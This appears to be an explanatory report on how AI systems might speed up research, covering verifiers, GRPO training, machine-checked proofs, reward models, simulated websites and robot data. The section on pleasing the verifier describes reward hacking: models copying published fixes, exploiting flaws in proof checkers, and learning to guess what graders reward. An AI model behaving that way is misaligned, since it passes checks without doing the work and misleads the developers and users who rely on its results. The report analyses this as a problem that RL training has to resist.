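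Forethought identifies a further problem, which it calls the paradigm tax. Today's models work well with the Transformer because they were trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs involving it. If AI systems replaced it with a new architecture, no such literature would exist for the new one. A few papers by the system that invented it would not be enough, because models still learn much less from each example than people do. AI systems might therefore match human researchers on familiar methods but fall behind them on methods the AI systems invented.

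Developers could respond by having AI write thousands of varied examples of a new method, or by improving how well models learn from a few. Both take time and computing power, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. If developers avoided unfamiliar methods instead, they would give up some of the most promising research. Forethought notes that people also have to learn new methods from scratch, and that thousands of copies of an AI system could eventually practise at once. It thinks these problems are unlikely to make the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

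Forethought illustrates why a slower intelligence explosion could still accelerate. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If every step takes 50% longer, the two stages last six months and six weeks, so the second is still much shorter than the first. In the formula above, the shortage reduces *k* but does not change *r*.

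That result depends on the handicap being the same at each stage. Forethought reasons that it is, because neither stage can draw on human data. But the lack of human data could be a greater handicap at later stages, since good training tasks may become harder to design, or their results harder to check, as the work moves further beyond what anyone understands. A handicap that grew with capability would reduce *r* as well.

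In Forethought's example, the first stage takes 1.5 times as long as it otherwise would, and the second would have to take six times as long before the acceleration disappeared. But the example starts from a very steep acceleration. If the stages would otherwise have lasted four months and three months, slowing the first 1.5-fold and the second twofold would be enough to make them equal.

The history is too short to show which pattern is more likely. Forethought observes that developers' data has already come close to the ceiling in many areas. If software progress has not slowed in those areas, which Forethought considers plausible, the effect may be small. Forethought also allows that progress could speed up once AI passes the ceiling. If data becomes steadily harder to improve as it nears the ceiling, past trends already include that difficulty, and passing the ceiling would remove it.

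A reader commenting on Forethought's paper suggests that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, which may itself require learning from few examples. If so, AI systems would need roughly human sample efficiency before progress could accelerate, but Forethought expects the acceleration to help produce that efficiency. Forethought replies that AI could compensate for poor judgement with constant testing, long reasoning and sheer numbers, and that humans would in practice keep doing the parts with little data. This could work for cheap experiments but is less convincing for the large training runs that Greenblatt identifies as the weak point.

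### From AI research to other jobs

At the end of the explosion, AI would be superb at AI research but would have little data on most other work. Forethought replies that a learning algorithm can work in new fields even when the network it trained does not. A network trained on chess will play Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games when its developers ran it on each. Engineers developed the Transformer for text and then found that it also worked for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved among hunter-gatherers, yet they can learn string theory.

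On this view, automation could still be rapid despite evidence that trained networks generalize poorly. A system does not need to know how to prepare a company's accounts when it is first deployed, provided that it can learn as quickly as a trainee accountant.

The examples from computing support only part of that claim. AlphaZero learned Go from millions of games against itself, and Transformers learned about images from very large collections of them. Both show that a learning method can succeed in a new domain where data is plentiful. Forethought's argument also requires that a method which learns from *little* data in one domain will do so in another. Human learning is better evidence for this, but it is a single case, and Reed notes that human learning evolved in response to a varied set of real problems.

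The distinction is also less clear for in-context learning, one of the methods that Forethought and Greenblatt consider promising. A model learns a task from material in its context while its weights stay fixed. The trained network then acts as the learning algorithm, so its skill at learning might itself transfer poorly. Forethought acknowledges that this is an in-between case. Greenblatt thinks training on many environments that reward quick adaptation would solve the problem. He points to models that can now learn as much about a large program in an hour as a person might in a few weeks, though they still fall short of someone who has worked on it for years.

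Even an efficient learner needs something to learn from. Forethought proposes that, for each job, 1,000 people record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras for four months. That gives

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 person-years

of experience per job, many times what one person gains in a career. The calculation assumes that the whole world cooperates. Forethought's larger doubt is whether companies would share their records, and it expects some skills to be so specific that AI would have to learn by shadowing the one person who has them.

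The 333 person-years would also consist of recordings no longer than four months each. If the 1,000 accountants' employers ended their financial years on dates spread evenly through the calendar, the recordings would cover about 333 year-ends, but they would not show whether an allowance for unpaid bills proved right a year later. That much data might be ample for skills that people exercise daily, but it could be far too little for work in which the same person has to deal with the consequences of a decision for several years.

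McIntyre warned in Transformer that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. Forethought answers that AI would by then learn from messy data as people do. That may be right, but it assumes that the explosion has already produced human-level sample efficiency. The main evidence that AI can reach that level is that humans have it. Forethought concedes that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far. The efficiency trends behind its forecasts mostly measure savings in computing power, which do not imply that a model can learn a job from proportionally fewer examples.

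Reed's remaining objection is that automated researchers would need real problems to judge a learning algorithm. Forethought proposes that they develop a method on some digital tasks and then test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialized accounting software and old government computer systems. They would also use a few real-world tasks. If the method worked on all of these, Forethought argues, it would probably work on ordinary jobs.

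This answers much of Reed's objection, because choosing between two methods takes far less data than training a model for every job. If one method did better on two-thirds of all jobs, a trial on about fifty of them would usually show it. AI companies could begin with their own accountants, lawyers and recruiters, without first deploying AI throughout the economy.

A trial of whether AI can run a profitable company, however, might take years, and a faster computer would not shorten it. Patel made a similar point about OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose weaknesses became clear only once people tried to use the finished model. Greenblatt suggests testing systems on unfamiliar real tasks for a few days and inferring how they would do over longer periods. That inference is doubtful where short-term and long-term success conflict, as when a manager raises this quarter's profit by neglecting maintenance.

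Greenblatt also argues that AI could transform the world without mastering such work. Systems that were extremely good at designing chips, factories and robots could build an enormous new economy while remaining mediocre at politics. Forethought, too, expects AI to improve much more slowly at distant occupations than at AI research during the explosion. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within the following year, far sooner than Reed expects.

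## What can be checked automatically

Reed and Greenblatt disagree partly about how much training data developers can make with computers alone, without paying experts or waiting for customers. Automatic checking is the cheapest way to make this data, because a program can pick out the successful rollouts and nobody has to write down how to do the tasks.

### How a verifier turns computing power into data

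*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. DeepSeek's researchers took a pretrained model and applied RL directly on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, skipping the usual intermediate stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. Simple programs checked its answers. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place so that a program could compare it with the answer key. In programming, its code had to pass prepared test cases. The model was also rewarded for keeping its reasoning and answer in the required format.

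DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which grades each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same question. The model makes *n* attempts, and the verifier gives them the rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. The algorithm then calculates a score for each attempt, called its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9.

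The algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It limits how far a single update can shift the odds of any attempt and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. The adjusted model then attempts new questions, and the cycle repeats.

Older methods trained a second network to predict how well the model would do and compared each attempt with that prediction. GRPO instead compares each attempt with the average for all attempts at the same question, which saves computing power. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with many more attempts per question because each attempt is scored only against the others.

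If all attempts at a question fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. One variant of the method, DAPO, discards questions that produce no successes, according to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Another, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation, because dividing inflates the advantages on questions where nearly all attempts get the same result.

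In each training step, DeepSeek's model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million attempts over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%, well above that of the average human competitor. No person had shown the model how to reason through the training problems, but it owed its initial 15.6% accuracy to pretraining.

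### When checking is not enough

The earlier formula for the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, shows why that starting point is valuable. Suppose a developer allows 64 attempts at each task. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, about 47% of these groups of 64 contain at least one success. If it succeeds on 0.01% of attempts, only about 0.6% do.

Even with a perfect verifier, the harder task still requires earlier data, because the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts on average. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, according to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. At that length, one success on the harder task would take 120 million tokens. If demonstrations or better pretraining raised the success rate from 0.01% to 1%, about 74 times as many groups would be useful for the same computing power.

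Developers can partly make up for missing demonstrations by arranging tasks in order of difficulty. Barber and Denain's interviewees usually wanted the model to succeed at a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested mixing tasks that the model never solves with others that it solves 5% or 30% of the time, because practice on the easier tasks can help it learn to solve the harder ones. In some systems, one model invents tasks near the limit of another model's ability. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, a survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), found that most such methods still work only where a program can check the answers, or need people to check the new tasks.

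The verifier's own mistakes matter most on hard tasks. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right and *f* the share of wrong attempts that the verifier passes. If the verifier passes every right attempt, the share of rewarded attempts that are actually right is

*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If 1% of attempts are right and the verifier passes all of those plus 5% of the wrong ones, only about 17% of the rewarded attempts are right. If the verifier passes just 0.1% of the wrong ones, that share rises to about 91%.

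| Attempts that are right | Rewarded attempts that are right, if the verifier passes 5% of wrong ones | The same, if it passes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy tasks can thus be nearly useless at the edge of a model's ability, where developers most want new data. When a wrong attempt passes, GRPO gives it the same advantage as a right one. Wrong attempts that pass for many unrelated reasons may teach the model little, but if they share a trick, training makes that trick more common and the verifier's error rate rises above 5%.

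### Wei's claim about verification

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet, but finding out whether it benefits the population would take years.

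Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

Each of these would help in GRPO. Fast checks that run in parallel let a developer score more rollouts. Scores that closely match real quality keep *f* low. Ranking attempts helps with the hardest tasks, because the algorithm can reinforce the best attempt in a group even when every attempt fails.

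Verifiability also depends partly on what developers prepare. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that a good set of test cases does the same for many programs. Preparing the key or the tests takes work, but each check afterwards takes almost no effort.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar claim a few months later, saying that verifiability best predicts what AI can learn to do. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he adds that the environment must allow a fresh start after each attempt and be efficient enough for a great many attempts. An auditor may reach a clear verdict on last year's accounts, for example, but the company cannot repeat the year.

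Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have now solved most of them. He also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because there are few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Wei has not measured verifiability either, so "proportional" is best read as "closely related". His claim covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", but the arithmetic above shows that being possible is not enough, since a model that succeeds once in a billion attempts gains nothing in practice from an excellent verifier.

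Wei's favourite example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. This problem satisfies all five conditions. AlphaEvolve doesn't have to learn anything that would help with other problems, because the goal is only to find a good answer to the current one. Wei predicted that AI would solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

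### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Research mathematics is a harder test of the claim, because open problems have no answer key and someone has to check each proof. In 2025 a person usually did the checking. Scientific American reported that three former medallists graded the proofs an experimental OpenAI system wrote for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The system scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems, and it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

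Proof assistants can check mathematical proofs automatically. Lean, the one mathematicians use most, is a programming language in which theorems and proofs are written as code, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Epoch AI requires formal proofs in a benchmark of open conjectures because checking a final answer can pass wrong solutions and fail right ones. A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation.

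Lean can also supply the rewards for training. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes doing this with GRPO for theorem proving. Since Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, a developer can search for correct proofs even when they are so rare that a less accurate verifier would accept more wrong proofs than correct ones.

In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finishing a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems for computers to check. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the model followed a 1995 account of the existing human proof, so its work was an enormous translation. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who wrote the post, had been working on a Lean proof of the theorem himself. The same month OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow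 can break down. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that OpenAI put its results fully into Lean.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems the model attempted.

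The quality of the checking varied. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The three had no Lean code and contained a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), also by Buzzard. Even when a paper had Lean code, its main theorem had not always been checked. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 cases in which the code did not state the paper's main theorem, in a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper was on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main result in its code was a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean" could easily have been misled.

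The most famous result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from its predicted value. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there is no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

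The day after the release, mathematicians and programmers who work on Lean and its library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. The proof then passed several separately written checkers. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of them checked the whole proof in under half an hour. He ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

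This case strongly supports the idea that easy checking matters. Mathematicians accepted the proof within a day, before anyone understood it, and could have done very little with it without Lean. But the case doesn't fit Wei's conditions exactly, because the checks took hours and a Lean proof either passes or fails, with no partial credit. The verifier also didn't guide the search by itself. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) relays his account of steering Claude from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

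The final checks also don't show that Lean supplied the rewards when Anthropic and OpenAI trained these models. OpenAI's olympiad team told Sequoia Capital in *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that they had used general-purpose RL on hard-to-verify tasks, not formal tools. Models may therefore have improved at mathematics partly because developers found ways to reward good written arguments, with Lean confirming the results afterwards.

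AI is also making more of mathematics checkable. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model verify their own papers. Models can also find errors in ordinary written proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

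Such a translation into Lean may not correspond to the written proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing this mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but checking it does not verify the argument that people read. A developer who rewarded only the Lean version would train a model to find valid proofs, not to explain them correctly.

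### What software tests miss

Programs and proofs are both code, but it is easier to specify completely what a proof must show than what a program must do. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues note that the theorem's formal statement takes nine lines. Any valid proof of those nine lines establishes the theorem. A company that wants new payroll software could not specify everything it needs even in nine pages. Alperen Keles asks whether two people would ever write exactly the same tests for a system. They would not, so the tests reflect one person's view of what matters.

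In a typical RL task for programming, a model receives a real project with a bug that causes some tests to fail. It must make those tests pass without breaking the ones that already do. These checks are quick and cheap, which is partly why programming was among the first subjects developers used for RL. But a researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, though only some make good engineering choices.

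Reed cites a finding that maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written solutions that automatic graders accept, which suggests how large this gap can be. Maintainers decide what goes into a project and have to live with the result. Training a model with those graders would reward much code that maintainers do not want.

The tests are still useful, because code that fails them is usually wrong. A rejected solution may also be useful if a reviewer could fix its faults in a few minutes. But the finding suggests that progress within software will be uneven. If Wei is right, models should improve faster at passing tests than at writing code that is easy to change five years later, because no quick test measures that.

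Developers have extended automatic checks from code to other work on a computer. *UI-Mate* (2026), by a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes an agent that operates ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen. After each attempt, a verifier inspects only the final state of the computer, not the steps the agent took, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. For example, it might look for a particular file in a particular folder.

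The Tencent team found that even within this one field, the data depends on how easy tasks are to set up. Short tasks in a single application are plentiful because they are easy to produce, while long workflows, transfers of information between applications and recovery from mistakes remain scarce. The agent's results show a similar divide. It scored 77.0% on an established test of general computer use, but fully completed 41.0% of the team's own set of 100 longer office tasks, though on average it got 76.9% of the way. The model it was built from had fully completed about 23% of them.

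Programs check both sets of tasks, so ease of checking cannot explain the difference between 77.0% and 41.0%. The office tasks are longer, and a single mistake can spoil the result. Wei's conditions explain why developers can train an agent like this, but they don't predict how well it will do work that the training tasks seldom cover.

### Work without an answer key

*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that AI performed at expert level in some easily checked areas but fell short of it elsewhere. It drew on interviews, mostly with experts who expect today's methods to be enough for human-level AI. Strategic decisions are hard to check because their outcomes may take years to appear, and even then it can be unclear which decision caused them. Work that depends on taste or intuition is also hard to check, because qualified people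 disagree about it.

One substitute for a program is a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people or another model would prefer. DeepSeek used one for general questions in the later stages of training R1. To create its training data, the researchers asked an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge pairs of answers to the same question. It judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, because a judge may favour whichever answer it reads first. The researchers averaged the scores and kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also made sure that the preferred answers were about as long as the rejected ones overall, since the reward model might otherwise learn to favour longer answers.

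This produced 66,000 pairs for training the reward model. The researchers trained another reward model for safety, on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. They used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of RL, because more steps could lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to require. By contrast, DeepSeek had run rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps, and it chose not to use reward models for mathematics and code at all. DeepSeek therefore found learned reward models useful late in training, but could not train with them for nearly as long as it could with an answer key.

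A rubric gives an AI judge more specific questions to answer. For a set of annual accounts, the judge might check whether the cash figure matches the bank statement, whether the notes explain the allowance for unpaid bills, and whether the accountant queried an unusual payment. Partial marks also let GRPO improve the model when no attempt is perfect, because an attempt that meets six criteria out of ten scores higher than one that meets three.

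Separate criteria can also reduce false passes. If a judge wrongly approves a failed criterion 5% of the time and its mistakes are independent, an answer that fails two criteria will receive full marks only 0.25% of the time. But the mistakes may well be correlated, since confident writing could sway the judge on every criterion at once. Some criteria also cover only the appearance of good work. For example, a judge can confirm that the notes explain the allowance for unpaid bills without being able to tell whether the customers will pay.

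Developers can also score each step of a long task instead of only the result, so that the model learns where it went wrong. Huang and colleagues found that the benefits were inconsistent, and smaller in creative writing than in logical work such as coding. Models sometimes learned to repeat trivial patterns that scored highly. The scoring models were also mostly poorly calibrated and gave some intermediate steps too much credit. One remedy is to reward the improvement from each step to the next and cap the reward, so that repetition earns less.

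OpenAI's olympiad team succeeded even though proofs are hard for a program to mark, which shows that a lack of automatic checks doesn't rule out rapid progress. But olympiad proofs still have an agreed standard that three medallists can apply in a short time, which satisfies the most basic of Wei's conditions. A company's decision to enter a new market fails that condition, because its directors may still disagree ten years later about whether it was wise. Better AI judges should therefore help most with work that experts can assess reliably but slowly, such as a legal brief or a tax opinion. They can help much less where the experts themselves don't know the answer.

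### When models learn to please the verifier

Reward hacking also affects tasks with automatic checks. Barber and Denain's interviewees called resistance to it the most important quality of an RL environment. A model asked to repair a program may search the internet for the published solution. If the environment includes the project's full history, the model may find the later change that fixed the bug and copy it. Copied solutions pass every test, but copying them gives the model no practice in repairing programs. One founder said closing such gaps takes many rounds of correction. Barber and Denain add that although models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, resistance to it remained a top priority.

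Even Lean had a flaw in its kernel in 2026 that could let a false proof through, and Buzzard reports that some mathematicians worry about AI systems exploiting other flaws. The people who checked the Riemann proof therefore worked from an inert export of it that malicious code in the original could not affect. Two of their checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false result. Few other fields could protect a verifier so thoroughly. In law, for example, nobody can prove that an AI judge will never give full marks to a bad brief.

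If an AI judge gives higher scores to long or confident answers, RL will train a model to produce them, whether or not they are better. A model trained with many such judges may also learn a general habit of working out what each one rewards.

Developers usually want the skill and use the verifier only to teach it. When the verifier rewards what the user wants, as when it checks a proof of a correctly stated theorem, a model trained to score well will also serve the user. Otherwise, scores can keep rising with more training while the model's output moves further from what the user wants.

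Adding more kinds of tasks may not solve the problem. A trick that fools one spreadsheet checker won't work in a programming task, but guessing what the grader looks for can raise scores in both. Real problem-solving skill also raises scores in both, so variety may strengthen that skill along with the unwanted habit of guessing. The balance between the two should depend on how often graders can be fooled, which is likely to happen most in the work that is hardest to check.

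## What can be simulated

A verifier can score a proof or a program as soon as a model has written it. Many other tasks depend on how something responds while the model is working. An agent booking a flight needs to see the page that loads after each click, and a robot lifting a cup needs to detect when the cup slips. Developers can let the model practise on the real website or cup, or build a simulator. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) defines a simulator as a program that encodes how a system behaves and then reproduces that behaviour. The record of each run can serve as training data.

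A useful training simulator has to get the consequences of actions right, offer varied enough situations and cost little per attempt. If the consequences are wrong, the model learns moves that fail in reality. If the situations are too alike, the model can memorize them. RL needs so many attempts that even a small price adds up. At a dollar each, the five million attempts behind DeepSeek-R1 would have cost $5 million.

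Board games meet all three conditions. A program that follows the rules of chess reproduces the game exactly, so there is no sim-to-real gap. The number of possible positions is practically unlimited, and simulating a game takes very little computing. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random moves, knowing only the rules, and played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours on thousands of specialized chips. It overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours. Because it was playing itself, the games became harder as it improved.

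Software comes closest to this among practical domains, because developers can write a program that behaves much like another program.

### Practice copies of websites

Live websites are awkward places to train agents. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) explain in *Fara-1.5* that tasks go out of date, many need a login and some sites restrict bots. An agent also cannot safely practise irreversible actions, such as paying for a hotel. The team's previous method produced checked attempts on live sites for about $1 each, but the agent never saw a purchase completed or a message sent.

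The team therefore built working replicas of six kinds of service, including email, a calendar and a marketplace. For each replica, people first recorded themselves using the real service. A coding agent then wrote a copy with its own database, and people tried it and reported buttons that didn't work and cases it didn't handle, usually over three to five rounds. The team can reset the database after every attempt. They can also compare its contents before and after the attempt, which gives an AI judge an exact list of changes to check instead of a few screenshots.

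An earlier agent trained only on the open web completed 18.8% of new tasks on these replicas, while one trained partly on the replicas completed 71.8%. The earlier agent had evidently learned little from public pages about the work people do after logging in.

The team also tested whether training on copies of websites improves performance on the originals. They built replicas of four real sites (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub), had an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempt tasks on them, and trained a much smaller model to imitate the successful attempts. On the live sites, that model completed 83.4% of tasks, compared with 73.4% for a control model trained on a small amount of data from other sites and 89.8% for a model trained on the team's full collection. The gain was largest on Hugging Face, from 59.5% to 73.0%.

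Practice on a good copy clearly transfers. The experiment doesn't show whether it helps as much as the same amount of practice on the original, because the control model had no practice on the four sites.

Website replicas are also becoming practical to make in bulk. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a coding agent rebuilds a site from screenshots, then refines the copy until it runs reliably. *Weblica* (2026) describes 44,227 tasks on 2,560 generated training sites that respond within about 50 to 150 milliseconds. *WebHarbor* (2026) is smaller, with 153 human-checked sites that support logins and save changes. A small model trained on WebHarbor with RL became competitive with leading open-source agents on live websites.

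Developers have to build variety into simulated websites deliberately. *Weblica* found that generated sites drifted towards the same look and content unless the researchers specified different categories and visual styles. More attempts on the same few sites don't make up for a lack of variety, according to Awadallah and colleagues. The sites also have to work. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that agents learned better when developers verified that each task was feasible and that the site kept track of its state. If a shop's site loses the contents of the basket, an agent can do everything right and still fail the check.

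### Language models as simulators

Instead of building a copy, developers can have a language model make up the response to each action. *Agent-World* (2026) contrasts this approach with practice environments built in code. A model used this way is called a world model, and it predicts what happens next given a situation and an action. To simulate a shop, for example, it writes the page that a customer would see after clicking "buy". Developers don't have to program the shop, but the page may be wrong.

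*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with training on real interfaces. The researchers used the same procedure to collect similar numbers of practice attempts from each, then trained small models on them. Models trained on simulated screens completed 6.28% of tasks on a web test, compared with 4.31% for those trained on real ones, and 8.6% on a phone test, compared with 4.7%. The researchers suggest that the real sites often gave the agent little to learn from. Searches returned nothing and settings pages required a login, whereas the simulator could always invent a result or an account.

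The scores are very low, however. The phone test has only 116 tasks, so the difference there amounts to about five of them.

A much stronger result comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose Qwen team built a simulator for search engines, command lines, phones and other software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that the simulator learned from more than 10 million records of real interactions. The team then used it to train search agents in 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database with several hundred rows of invented facts. One world included a 2029 ranking of smartphone makers, with real brands and invented models. The agent couldn't answer from memory because the facts were new, and it was unlikely to mistake them for real ones later.

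The researchers tested the agents on collecting information from the real web into tables. They scored the tables with F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong entries. Training in the fictional worlds raised the score from 34.0 to 50.3. The same starting model, trained for the same number of steps with a live search engine, reached 45.6. A larger model that started at 70.1 gained only 3.9 points from the fictional worlds.

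Agents learned more from an imitation search engine than from a real one because the simulator's designers knew what the agents were bad at and made them practise it. They instructed the simulator to show only fragments of an answer in its search results, so that the agents had to open the pages. Agents trained this way came to open 4.0 pages per attempt, up from 2.5. Those trained on the live engine dropped to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough information.

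Without such instructions, simulation did little. On a test of using office and programming tools, the score of an agent trained in the uncontrolled simulator fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the team specified the starting conditions and planted particular faults, such as a tool that returned an error, the agent scored 36.1%. The second version used about the same computing power but more information about the task.

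### Whether a model can simulate what it does not know

The Qwen team also measured how closely simulated responses matched real ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model scored about 70 for calls to software tools and 68 for software engineering, but only 38 for web search. The result of a file edit depends mostly on the file and the edit, which are both in the simulator's input, but search results depend on facts about the world. A simulator that lacks those facts has to make them up.

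Training the simulator on real records made it considerably more useful. In another experiment, the team simulated about 4,000 tasks from people's everyday computer work and trained an agent on them. The agent's scores on two tests barely moved when an ordinary Qwen model was the simulator, but rose by 4.3 and 7.1 points with the specially trained one. Developers may therefore need less real data to train each new agent, but they have used a great deal of it to build the simulator.

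Errors in a simulation can also corrupt the reward. *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that an agent trained in a hallucinated environment learns to maximize a faulty score. The problem may grow as the agent improves. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, explains that a better agent reaches situations the simulator was not built for, where the simulator's responses diverge from those of any real system. The survey found the largest gap between simulation and reality in simulated people. Language models playing users tend to make an agent look more capable than it is.

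A model can still provide useful practice beyond its own knowledge. Rephrasing a failed search and comparing two sources are skills that don't depend on whether the facts are true, which is why the fictional worlds worked. Working through an invented company's muddled ledger would be useful practice for the same reason. But a simulator couldn't teach whether customers who plead for more time usually pay in the end, because that depends on how real customers behave and the simulator would only reproduce its existing assumptions.

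### Four sources of robot data

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) points out that there has never been a public collection of robots doing things correctly that is equivalent to the web data that language models started with. Developers have four main ways to make one.

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task, such as folding a shirt, while cameras and sensors record it. A model then learns to predict the robot's next movement from the camera footage. The data fit the robot exactly, but every hour of data requires an hour with a robot and an operator. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. According to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, the American company Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours in a year for its first model, roughly five years of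 full-time work for one operator.

Robotics equipment has become much cheaper. *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk* (Plappert, 2026) describes buying an industrial-grade arm, two cameras and the controls for under €5,000. A comparable setup that Plappert used at OpenAI around 2019 cost about ten times as much. The price of the operator's time has not fallen as much.

People can record training data for robots without using a robot. They wear cameras while they work, and a model learns from their hand movements. *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot* puts the parts for one wearable rig at about $600, compared with $40,000 to $60,000 for a standard teleoperation station. In November 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of such recordings, with continuous head and hand tracking, from a collection of a million hours (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000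 hours of human motion data*). The full collection is a hundred times larger than Physical Intelligence's. But the recordings don't show how hard a person gripped, and a robot with two metal fingers can't copy everything a hand does.

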